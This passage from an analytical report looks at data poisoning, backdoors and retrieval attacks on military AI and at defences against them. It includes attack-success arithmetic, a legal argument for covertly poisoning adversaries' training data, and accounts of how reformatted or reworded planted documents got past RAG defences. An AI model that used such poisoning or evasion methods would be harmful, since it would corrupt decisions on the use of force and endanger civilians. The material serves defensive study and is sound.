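The threshold depends on the response. Sending an aircraft to look carries little risk. Boarding the ship of a nuclear-armed state could start a fight, so C is much higher and the evidence should be stronger. If C were a quarter of L, the threshold would be 20 percent. A false report that justifies a reconnaissance flight may be far too weak to justify a boarding.

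The greatest danger comes from the other side's reaction. Suppose a planted report leads state A to think that state B is preparing an attack, and A moves missiles and calls up troops. B's satellites detect the missiles, and B's software correctly reports that the risk of war has risen. B then mobilises too, which gives A's analysts genuine evidence that seems to confirm the planted report. By then, finding and deleting the planted report may not end the crisis, because the later reports are true. Faster analysis makes this worse if it leads either government to respond before anyone has traced the first report or asked the other side for an explanation.

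No publicly known case has followed this sequence from planted data to a clash between states. The accidental error in the Chinese ship case came closest to the final steps. One anonymous source told CNN that the error "almost started a war", according to Business Today. That is one person's judgement, and nobody knows how China would have responded.

An adversary planning a surprise attack could also plant false warnings to cause the loss of trust that Simpson described in The Forge, so that the government dismisses a later, correct warning.

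## What an attacker can and cannot achieve

To change an enemy's decision with a falsehood, an attacker first needs the enemy's system to take it in. The falsehood then has to get past any filtering, by software or by an analyst, and change an output that someone will act on. This has to happen at the right time, and the deception has to go unnoticed until the enemy has acted.

### Why a specific effect is hard to achieve

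Suppose that an army plans to cross a river by a certain bridge next Thursday and wants the enemy's software to report that the bridge has collapsed. It plants a false report online. There might be a 50 percent chance that the enemy's system collects the report, a 50 percent chance that the report passes the filters, and a 20 percent chance that it changes the assessment of the bridge. There might then be a 20 percent chance that the change comes in the few days before the crossing, and a 50 percent chance that nobody discovers the trick in time. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of success is

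0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005

or one in 200.

An attacker who only wants to make the enemy's assessments less reliable has an easier task. A wrong output on any subject and on any day will do. Discovery does less harm too, because staff who find one false report have to spend time looking for others. If a report that passes the filters has a 60 percent chance of causing an error somewhere, the chance of success is

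0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15

or 30 times as high. All these figures are invented, but the gap would remain with other plausible numbers because the specific plan has more conditions to meet. The general attack also achieves less, since the error may concern something that nobody cares about.

### What repeated attempts can and cannot do

False reports are cheap, so the army can plant many of them. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one achieves the specific effect is

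1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With 500 attempts it is 92 percent. The defender's costs rise too, and Hershkovitz points out that detection, verification and repair are often expensive when the attack is not. Cyber operations are partly comparable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) says that the publicly known ones have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, mostly because they depend on scarce experts, and that AI could ease that shortage. Language models could similarly write false reports that once required a large staff.

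But attempts are rarely independent. If the enemy's system collects no open sources about bridges, all 500 reports fail. If the 50 percent chance of collection applies to the whole campaign rather than to each report, the chance of success cannot exceed 50 percent. The Pravda network's uneven results also suggest that publishing in volume is not enough to guarantee success.

Exposure may be a tighter limit. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding and a 2 percent chance of leading the defender to discover the campaign and shut it down. Even if the attacker can keep trying indefinitely, the chance that success comes before exposure is

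0.005 / (0.005 + 0.02) = 20%

Planting more reports of the same kind doesn't raise this figure. The attacker would have to make each report more effective or harder to detect, which takes more work.

### How the routes compare

The conditions are easier or harder to meet depending on where the false data enters.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Time before it can work | How the attacker might learn the result |
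|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | An object or signal within a sensor's range | Minutes to days | Watching the enemy fire or move |
| Training data | Text or images in the training set, or an insider | Months to years | Testing a public model trained on similar data |
| Retrieved documents | A page or file that the search will find | Hours to weeks | Asking a public chatbot with web access |
| Stored records | A break-in or an insider | Almost at once | Keeping access to the system |

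An attacker has the most control over timing when altering a scene and the least when poisoning training data. However, Zhang and colleagues found that many attempts to hide objects from AI were infeasible because they required too much knowledge.

Strom, a US Marine Corps major, tried to compare evasion and poisoning on a common scale in *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), a master's thesis at the Corps' staff college. Strom imagined an army that trains a program on open-source pictures to recognise military vehicles. An attacker could poison the training set by altering a correctly labelled picture before it is added, or evade recognition by altering the camouflage or outline of a real vehicle on the battlefield.

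For the simulation, Strom replaced the pictures with points on a plane. The points formed two clusters, one for each type of object, and a simple classifier called linear discriminant analysis drew a line between them. He then calculated how far he would have to move a target point for it to be misclassified (evasion), and how far he would have to move a single training point for the retrained classifier to misclassify the unaltered target (poisoning). Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning change was on average 164.9 times as large as the evasion change.

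Much of this difference probably arises because the classifier places the line using the average position of each cluster. In a cluster of n points, moving one point by a distance D moves the average by only D/n. The ratio should therefore grow with the size of the training set, so 164.9 is not a general measure of how much harder poisoning is. Souly and colleagues found no such dependence on the amount of training data for backdoors in large language models.

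Strom's poisoned classifiers also became worse at everything else, keeping on average only 77.5 percent of their original accuracy. An ordinary test would reveal this drop. The attack on a second kind of classifier, a support vector machine, was too unreliable for a comparison.

The size of a change is also a poor measure of the effort it takes. Evasion requires altering every vehicle the attacker wants to protect, whereas a poisoned model may misidentify such vehicles for as long as it stays in use. Strom recommended studying attacks that combine evasion and poisoning.

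### Working without feedback

Strom's attacker knew both the algorithm and the exact training data. When he gave the attacker only the statistical distribution behind the data, he noted that the attacker was at a considerable disadvantage. A real attacker would usually know less than that, and might never find out whether the attack had worked.

An attacker who plants a web page to mislead a public chatbot can question the chatbot and rewrite the page until the answer changes. Outsiders cannot do this with a model on a classified network. If the military has bought a commercial model, the attacker can practise on the public version, but the military's copy may search different files and follow different instructions.

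Past deceivers found ways to check whether their deception was working. In 1944, Allied codebreakers read German messages that showed whether German intelligence believed in Patton's invented army. The questions that German handlers sent to double agents also revealed what the Germans did and didn't know. In the exercise at Zhurihe, the Red commander could see Blue firing at his decoys.

Feedback can also be false. The German handlers trusted agents whose reports the British were writing. A defender who discovers planted data today could leave it in place and pretend to believe it. The attacker would then rely on a deception that had already failed.

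Uncertainty about whether a backdoor still works matters most when lives depend on it. Suppose a commander sends vehicles past enemy drones, relying on a backdoor planted three years earlier to make the drones' software label the vehicles as friendly. If the enemy has since retrained the model or switched suppliers, the backdoor may no longer work, and the commander would find out only when the drones attacked. An attacker who only wants to cause errors doesn't take this risk.

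### What the public record holds

The studies and press investigations behind this debate report no confirmed case in which an adversary's disinformation changed a military AI system's assessment. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that compromised data can lead directly to wrong decisions on the use of force, but presents this as a risk, not as something that has happened. In the Breaking Defense opinion article *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, the analyst Mark Ginsberg calls it "unclear" whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoned models in its own systems. His evidence that the threat is real comes from civilian research.

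An older case, from the Vietnam War, involved computers but not modern AI. The US Air Force placed sensors in the jungles of Laos and processed their data by computer to find and attack North Vietnamese supply routes. The enemy "easily spoofed" this expensive system, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This shows that an army can deceive an automated pipeline in a real war with simple means. The Zhurihe exercise did involve AI, but the only opponent was another Chinese unit.

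The documented failures of recent systems have explanations other than disinformation. The error about the Chinese ship seems to have been accidental, and the Minab strike followed from an outdated record. Santoro (2026) argues in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* that a person consulting the same record would have made the same mistake.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A military that discovers planted data has good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would tell the attacker which method worked. The attacker will also stay silent so it can use the method again. Often the victim may not know, because a wrong answer caused by a planted document can look just like an ordinary chatbot error. Investigators may stop once they find that the chatbot was wrong.

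Bayes' rule gives a sense of how little the lack of a known case proves. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 percent chance that at least one such operation has succeeded. If a success had only a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the lack of a known case should lower the estimate to 47 percent. If it had a 60 percent chance, the estimate should fall to 29 percent. Anonymous officials revealed details of the Chinese ship report and the Minab strike, so military failures involving AI sometimes leak. But those officials knew that something had gone wrong, which the victim of a good deception may not.

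### The case for poisoning an enemy's data

Some military lawyers discuss poisoning as a weapon their own country could use. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published in Articles of War by West Point's Lieber Institute, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI before any war begins, so that, for example, enemy drones misidentify American vehicles. He expects this to be cheap for the attacker and expensive for the victim. His views are his own and not US policy.

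Conti thinks the most effective way to deliver the poison would be through a person, such as an engineer who works for the adversary or a source placed in a laboratory or with a military contractor, though he admits this is also the most difficult and riskiest way. An insider could solve the problems of both access and feedback. In support, Conti cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which reports that more than 90 percent of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after graduating. But graduates who stay in America are not working in Chinese military laboratories, so the figure is weak evidence of how many insiders an American agency could recruit.

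Conti's legal argument starts with Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president must approve such action in a formal finding and notify Congress. Conti argues that secretly degrading a foreign army's AI fits this definition, even in peacetime. A Defense Department manual on intelligence activities doesn't mention poisoning, but he reads its rules on exploiting foreign military technology as broad enough to include it. He envisages another intelligence agency leading the operation with the department's technical support, and cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a precedent for such cooperation.

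The law of armed conflict doesn't bind peacetime operations, but Conti would apply three of its principles as a matter of policy. Distinction would limit the poisoning to models with military uses, such as one that identifies military vehicles. Proportionality would require planners to avoid excessive harm to civilians, for instance by designing a trigger that works only in a clearly defined military situation. Military necessity would require a concrete advantage, and here Conti warns against claiming that poisoned data will "ensure" misidentification when it may only make it more likely.

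An operation approved under American law may still violate international law. In *Attacking Big Data*, an Articles of War piece based on their 2024 chapter, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Jensen examined operations against the data that China uses to develop AI. They concluded that poisoning the data is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced China in matters that international law leaves to each state. That would depend largely on the intended result. Corn and Jensen found no rule that bans cyber sabotage as such, and they say they are not advocating it.

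Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, sees this freedom as a problem. In *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026), he argues that the law of armed conflict can deal with poisoning once fighting has started, but that the most important operations happen before then. The law does not cover that earlier poisoning, even if the harm appears during a later war. He suggests using the Martens Clause, a principle that keeps basic humanitarian protections in force in cases that treaties don't cover. White concedes that most lawyers apply the clause only to armed conflict, and that extending it would not produce detailed rules.

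### Harm to civilians and the risk of escalation

White also compares poisoned data with poisoned fuel. Contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol has limited effects on civilians, but data moves between military and civilian systems.

In their November 2026 article, also carried by Homeland Security Newswire, Bresnick and Probasco argue that a state corrupting an opponent's data may intend only to fool a targeting system but end up causing economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation.

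Whether this defeats Conti's proposal depends on how the poisoned data is delivered. An insider who alters a private collection of tank pictures might affect only one military model, but this method is expensive and dangerous. Planting data in a public archive is much cheaper, but civilian developers and the companies that supply the attacker's own armed forces train on the same archive. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. An attacker will therefore find it hard to keep an operation both cheap and confined to its target.

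False navigation signals have already caused this kind of spillover, though without poisoning any model. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* cites estimates by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggesting that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 percent between January and August 2024 and affected hundreds of flights. Interference also makes satellite navigation unreliable for aid workers and emergency services. In one reported case, spoofing made a tanker near Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, appear to jump to Iran's Kharg Island. A sanctions check then froze the tanker's bank transactions for 45 days, although it had never entered Iran. This account comes from the head of the company Privateer, as relayed by the Russian site NewsInfo.Ru, so it needs independent confirmation.

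Poisoned data could escalate a conflict. A corrupted targeting model might strike a neutral country's ship. Conti accepts that if such a model killed civilians, the adversary could try to blame the United States. A government that found poisoned data in its warning system might also conclude that an attack was imminent, even if a foreign agency had planted the data years earlier as a precaution. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British foreign ministry, notes that plans for governing military AI rarely address how attacks on these systems could affect stability between states.

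Other researchers doubt that using AI by itself changes the threshold for escalation. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that states will respond mainly to physical effects, such as which target an attack hits and how many people die, but it also says that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception. So far, Bresnick and Probasco's main example of the danger is the accidental error about the Chinese ship.

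### When suspicion is enough

Conti counts the loss of trust as a benefit in itself. An army that doubts its targeting software may return to slower human methods, or keep using the software and make more mistakes. He also counts "misfires" as useful, which conflicts with his own advice on proportionality, because a misfire can hit civilians and the attacker cannot choose where it lands.

Doubt can also make a force abandon a system that nobody has tampered with. Suppose that a targeting program is right 95 percent of the time if it is sound and 60 percent if someone has poisoned it, and that staff working without it are right 85 percent of the time. If q is the probability of poisoning, the program's expected accuracy is

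0.95 − 0.35q

Expected accuracy falls below 85 percent once q, the probability of poisoning, exceeds about 29 percent. Judging by accuracy alone, a commander who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of poisoning should switch the program off. If the program had not been poisoned, the attacker has lowered the force's accuracy by ten percentage points without changing any data.

Creating that much doubt may be easier than planting a working backdoor. An attacker could leak a forged report of a successful attack, or let the defender find one altered file. The defender may then be unable to prove that the model is clean. Even an empty boast could raise this doubt. A security officer who reads that Russian planners claim to be training Western chatbots still has to decide whether to keep a chatbot running while staff investigate.

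## Technical defences for data and models

For data the defender controls, provenance records and digital signatures can remove some of this doubt by showing where each file came from and that nobody has changed it since. Other defences try to recognise false data, limit the damage it can do, or find a backdoor after training.

### Records and signatures

Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from the contents of a file. Changing one pixel or letter produces a different hash, so anyone who has the original hash can check whether a copy is unaltered. An attacker could pass this check by replacing both the file and its hash, so the sender also signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private key.

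NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends both methods. The US National Security Agency wrote it with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Britain and New Zealand, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies and owners of national security systems. The agencies also advise keeping a signed ledger in which staff can add entries but not change old ones. If someone crops an image, they sign the cropped version as a new entry. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data.

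Hashes work well against attackers who take over expired web addresses listed in a public dataset and replace the pictures there. According to the NSA, this attack can cost as little as $60 for one large dataset. If the dataset includes a hash of each original picture, the downloading software can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

The method doesn't work for pages collected from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare them with and legitimate pages change all the time. Wikipedia is an intermediate case. It publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can insert a false edit just before a page is copied. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them, but acknowledge that both measures depend on reviewers noticing the false edit.

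A signature proves who issued a file, not whether its contents are true. If the Russian defence ministry had signed its announcement that it had captured Volnoye, the signature would have been valid even though Ukraine still held the village. Curveball's false reports could also have carried valid signatures from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The guidance makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. The guidance also asks companies that sell AI models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but this certification cannot rule out an undiscovered backdoor.

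Provenance records may be more useful after a mistake, because staff who withdraw a false report can use them to find everything based on it.

### Filtering and duplicate removal

Before training, an anomaly detector can measure how much each item differs from the rest, for example in its wording, and flag outliers for removal. This catches gibberish and crude tampering but is much less useful against a fluent false article or a clean-label attack. The NSA calls filtering web-scale training data "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

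The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. The 250-document study and the experiments by Clarke and colleagues have since undermined this advice as a defence against backdoors, although more clean data may still help against a planted belief.

The guidance also says that a gradual loss of accuracy probably comes from ordinary changes in the world, while an abrupt loss is more likely to come from an attack. This rule could mislead in a war, because a military offensive also changes the data abruptly, and a patient attacker can poison the data slowly.

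Removing duplicates limits how often a model trains on the same falsehood. For example, a developer could have kept just one of Common Crawl's copies of the RT article about biological laboratories. For web data, the agencies also suggest a consensus check, such as trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. If developers remove duplicates before this check, they have no copies left to count. If they run the check first, they will trust whatever the Pravda network copies most. They would have to count separate origins instead of websites, which is much harder.

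### Detecting synthetic media

Many detectors for synthetic media are neural networks trained to tell real pictures, recordings or videos from generated ones by small traces the generators leave. Others look for a watermark, such as the one in the fake picture of the destroyed radar in Qatar. The Pentagon has paid for several such tools, including the Semantic Forensics research programme and a prototype from the company Hive, according to Mark Ginsberg's article in Breaking Defense.

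Ginsberg argues that these tools address the easier part of the problem. A detector can flag a fake video, but it can't reveal that the model summarising events in the South China Sea was trained on propaganda. He wants the Pentagon to set provenance standards for the training data of every model used in defence or intelligence work.

The Pentagon does not seem to have answered him publicly. The best argument for detection is a NATO experiment set in the fictional country of Valkenvania, where planners acted on a fabricated video, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*. The account comes from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and so has an interest in concluding that armed forces urgently need it. Still, a provenance standard for training data would not have stopped that video.

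Ginsberg is right that deepfake detection cannot find a poisoned model, but this is a reason to add other defences rather than to stop funding detection. His remedy is also limited, because a complete list of a language model's training sources could cover billions of pages, and an auditor would still have to find the few poisoned ones.

Detectors will also pass a genuine photograph with a false caption, as they would the "before" picture in the Qatar fake. They may be less accurate on people unlike those in their training data. NDU Press (2025), which described a classroom exercise on deepfakes in military intelligence, warned that algorithms built on American ethnic and racial categories may obscure differences within and between foreign populations.

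### Splitting the training data and taking a vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data without identifying it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed splitting the training data into separate slices and training one model on each. The system then classifies a new picture by taking the models' most common answer.

A fixed rule assigns each item to a slice using only the item's own content. For images, the researchers added up the pixel values, divided the total by the number of slices, and used the remainder to choose the slice. Adding a poisoned image therefore changes one slice, which affects one model and at most one vote.

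Suppose that 100 models vote on a vehicle, and 70 call it a rocket launcher while 30 call it a truck. Each poisoned picture can at most move one vote from "launcher" to "truck", which narrows the gap by two. The number of added or removed pictures that the result is certain to withstand is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the first and second answers, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the second answer and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With t = 1, r is 19. After 19 poisoned additions, the first answer would still lead by at least 51 to 49, but a twentieth could produce a tie.

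Altering an existing picture can do twice as much damage, because the changed content may lead the rule to put it in a different slice. One model then loses the original and another gains the altered version. The 70–30 vote is therefore certain to withstand only nine altered pictures, which could bring it to 52–48, while ten could produce a tie. If the attacker can change only labels, and the rule ignores labels when it assigns slices, each change affects one model and the vote is again certain to withstand 19.

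This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method and chooses which slices to poison. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors if planting them requires poisoning the training data. But it guarantees only that the poison will not change the vote, which may already have been wrong.

The method's main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and small photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test pictures were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

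| Training pictures | Models | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |
| Photographs (50,000) | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| Photographs (50,000) | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |

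Using more models helped with the digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. For the other two sets, it made each model so weak that the guarantee shrank. Ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 photographs usually exceed 90 percent accuracy, so even the best result in the table loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy in order to withstand nine poisoned pictures. Military images are probably more like the photographs than the digits.

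Training the 50 photograph models took only about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. Running them takes more computation, because every model has to classify every picture. For drone video at 30 frames a second, the 50 models would together have to make 1,500 classifications a second.

The trade-off is much better when only the labels are in doubt. In a second version of the method, every model learned general features from all the pictures but used labels only from its own slice. With 1,000 models, the vote on photographs was 89 percent accurate, and for half of the test pictures it withstood 392 changed labels. An armed force that trusts its images but hires outside workers to label them could use this version.

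*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantee by using each item to train several models in a planned pattern. However, there may be little room to improve the voting itself any further. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, these methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn as much as possible from each example. Large gains would then have to come from models that need less data.

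Partition voting offers little protection against an enemy who supplies many items. If a drone photographs 200 inflatable howitzers and analysts label them all "artillery", the pictures will spread across the slices of training data, and every model may learn the same mistake.

It is also impractical for large language models. A guarantee against 250 added documents would take at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. If a developer divided 260 billion tokens of text among them, each would learn from only about 520 million. Language models also write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers, which makes votes hard to count.

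### Inspecting a finished model for backdoors

An armed force that buys a trained model cannot divide up the training data, but it can examine the model. TrojAI, a programme set up for this purpose by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor, describes the programme's results.

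The teams developed two main ways of finding backdoors. One is weight analysis, which compares a model's parameters with those of models known to be clean or poisoned to find statistical anomalies. It is fast because the software doesn't have to run the model on any inputs. It worked much better on small models than on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor become too faint to separate from normal variation.

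Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. For a satellite-image model, the software might search for a small pattern that makes the model label almost any ship as friendly. In a common version of the method, it looks for the pattern δ that minimises

Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), "friendly") + λ · size(δ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ are pictures of various ships, and L measures how far the model's answer is from "friendly". λ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the pattern small. Any model will change its answer if the pattern covers the whole ship, but if a tiny symbol is enough, the model may have a backdoor. This method takes far more computing. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, especially as models grew.

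The tests also showed that ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may use the grass to recognise a cow, so grass acts as a trigger that nobody planted. A detector's alarm therefore does not prove sabotage, although an enemy could exploit an accidental weakness too.

Methods that worked on images often failed on text and needed considerable rework. The report describes the problem as unsolved for large language models. One difficulty is the number of possible triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, and testing a million of them a second would take about 32 years. Trigger inversion avoids trying every phrase, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which makes the search harder.

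A developer who finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it. The programme's methods reduced the danger, but Reese and colleagues write that defenders cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

### Answering from each document separately

An idea similar to partition voting can protect retrieval. In an ordinary system, the language model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

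Suppose a search for the Karsk bridge returns six passages, one of them planted. If the software sorts them into three pairs and the model answers from each pair separately, only one of the three answers can contain the planted claim. The software then counts how many answers contain each important word, keeps the common ones, and has the model write a final answer from those words without seeing the passages. Another version combines the model's predictions from the three pairs at every word of the answer.

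In tests with older models such as GPT-3.5, this defence reduced the success of two kinds of attack from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. On one set of questions about current events, the system answered 71 percent correctly without an attack. For 38 percent of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. Their tests mostly assumed one planted passage among ten. The proof applies even to an attacker who knows the defence, but only if useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, which may not be true in a data void.

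Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliabilityRAG* that reducing answers to keywords loses information, lowers performance when there is no attack, and works badly for long answers. Intelligence work poses another problem, because a conclusion that depends on combining a ship's manifest with an intercepted call cannot be drawn from either document separately.

Their own defence also gets a separate answer from each document, but a second model then compares every pair of answers for contradictions. The software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one whose documents ranked higher in the search. The language model then reads the chosen documents together, so it can still combine their facts. With 20 documents, this takes 20 answers, 190 comparisons and a search through about a million possible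 sets. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the comparison model rarely makes mistakes.

Xiang and colleagues do not rely on search rankings because attackers can manipulate them. But Shen and colleagues think reaching the top results is difficult because search engines have been countering such manipulation for more than two decades. This argument is stronger for the web than for a folder of captured documents, where the ranking may reflect only how closely each text matches the question.

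Splitting the collection before the search doesn't provide the same guarantee as partition voting because, as *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains, a vote protects a single decision, while a search returns several documents. Returning only the top document would solve this but could badly reduce the quality of the answers.

### Why copies defeat the vote

These defences all fail if planted documents form the majority. Suppose a search for the fuel depot returns three genuine, independent pages and seven that repeat one planted story. The vote is 7 to 3 for the falsehood, but it becomes 3 to 1 for the truth if the software counts the seven copies as one source.

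To do this, the software has to recognise the copies. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, planted groups of six passages that supported the same false answer. A filter that measured shared words caught every group of nearly identical passages but none of the groups in which a language model had varied the wording.

A filter that compared embeddings did better but raised false alarms. At one setting, it caught 85.8 percent of the reworded groups and wrongly matched 1.8 percent of pairs of genuine passages on the same topic. Ten retrieved passages make 45 pairs, so if errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match among ten genuine passages would be

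1 − (1 − 0.018)⁴⁵ ≈ 56%

Each false match would make the software count two independent reports as one. A stricter setting reduced false matches to 0.2 percent but caught only 2 percent of the reworded groups.

Rewording also made the attack more effective. When a model read six planted passages with two genuine ones and two irrelevant ones, it gave the attacker's answer 4.0 percent of the time if the planted passages were identical and 22.8 percent if they were reworded. But in both cases it gave the right answer less than a fifth of the time, and it often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) points out that researchers usually judge these defences by how many known attacks they stop. By that measure the identical copies look almost harmless, but they would still serve an attacker who only wants to make an enemy's assessments less reliable.

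Better text comparison cannot fully solve the problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method using only the reports can always tell copies from independent confirmation, because two witnesses may write the same sentence and one source may produce ten different ones. In the paper's experiment, language models wrote up to 32 reports from a single source, and software combined them as if they were independent. The software's stated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time with one report but only 26 percent with 32.

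Bara also tested a program that grouped reports by similarity to estimate how many sources they had. Changing how the reports were written changed its estimate by 1.4 groups on average. Quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Counting each source once requires knowing where information originated. A military can record this for its own reports but seldom knows it for web pages. A cautious system could count all pages of unknown origin as a single source. That would stop an adversary from adding weight to a claim by repeating it across many pages, but it would also discard confirmation from independent witnesses.

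### Attackers who know the defence

Many published success rates come from tests in which the attacker did not try to get around the defence. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) protected retrieval in three layers, by screening new documents, ranking retrieved documents by trust, and comparing answers from three companies' language models. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, this cut the attack's success rate from 79 percent to 1 percent.

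The researchers then changed only the format of the planted documents, removing the pasted question that opened each one and adding a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested passed the first layer, and the other two layers then gave no protection. The attack succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the same documents without any defence. Against an undefended system, the reformatted documents succeeded less often than the originals.

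The third layer failed because all three models read the same documents. In one test, they agreed almost perfectly while the attack succeeded nearly 99 percent of the time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that models need separate evidence to be independent, and that buying them from different companies does not make them so. They had also expected the last two layers to work as long as planted documents made up less than half of those retrieved, but on one collection the measured limit was 21 percent.

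Other studies report similar reversals. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval, describes a filter that caught every attack in a test where the attacker did not adapt, with false alarms on 1.5 percent of harmless cases. In a different study, an attacker with full knowledge of the defences made document detectors miss up to about 96 percent of planted texts.

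Keeping the details of a search system secret helps in some cases. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes attacks on a network security company's collection of 156,777 technical documents. Planted texts written for general security collections never appeared in the search results, partly because the company's documents had their own vocabulary and format. When the attacker knew which model computed the embeddings, the planted texts ranked first or second in all three scenarios. A military collection full of unit names and abbreviations might have similar protection until the enemy learned how its search worked, but three scenarios are too few to rely on.

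### Checking against a different kind of sensor

Physical evidence remains an obstacle even for an attacker who knows every filter. The article in Homeland Security Newswire distinguishes open and commercial data from the data that militaries and intelligence services collect with their own sensors. An attacker can place a decoy in front of those sensors but cannot easily alter what they record.

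Covariance intersection prevents copies from creating false precision, but software needs a separate test to find contradictions. A simple one divides the distance between two reported positions by the error expected in that distance:

d = |x_A − x_B| / √(P_A + P_B)

P_A and P_B are the variances of the two reports, whose errors must be independent. Suppose a ship's broadcast and a radar each have a stated typical error of 100 metres. The expected error in the distance between the two reported positions is about 141 metres. If the positions are 20 kilometres apart, d is about 141, far above a typical limit of 3, and the software should raise an alarm. If the spoofed position is only 300 metres from the true one, d is about 2.1 and the software will accept it, so the attacker can still deceive the system, but only by a small distance.

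An alarm shows that the two reports disagree, but it doesn't show which one is false. The sensors also have to work in physically different ways, because an inflatable howitzer that fools one camera will probably fool a second but may not fool an infrared sensor.

This check takes up satellite and drone time, which is too limited to cover every place named in a false report. It also works only for claims that a sensor can test. Radar can find a supertanker but cannot show who owns its cargo, and a signed document that names the owner may still be false.

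## Defences in testing, analysis and command

Radar can't show who owns a ship's cargo, so analysts have to judge a claim about ownership by the people and documents behind it. Intelligence services developed ways to do this long before they had AI, and most of these methods also work on a chatbot's answer.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Many NATO forces grade a report with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source's reliability from A (best) to E, and the number rates the claim's credibility from 1 (best) to 5. F and 6 mean that the source or the claim, respectively, cannot be judged. The two grades are separate because an honest observer can be fooled and a known liar sometimes tells the truth. For example, a well-maintained drone that photographs an inflatable howitzer might still deserve an A, but the claim that the howitzer is real might deserve only a 3 until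 an infrared sensor supports it.

An analyst who uses a chatbot should grade each source behind its answer, not the chatbot itself, and attach the grades to individual claims. An office that has found its chatbot right nine times out of ten might give all its answers a B. But the chatbot has not observed the fuel depot or bridge it describes, and its past accuracy is little evidence of whether the web page it has just retrieved is reliable. A page of unknown origin gets F6, which means that neither the source's reliability nor the claim's truth can be judged. Software should not convert that grade into a 50 percent chance that the claim is true.

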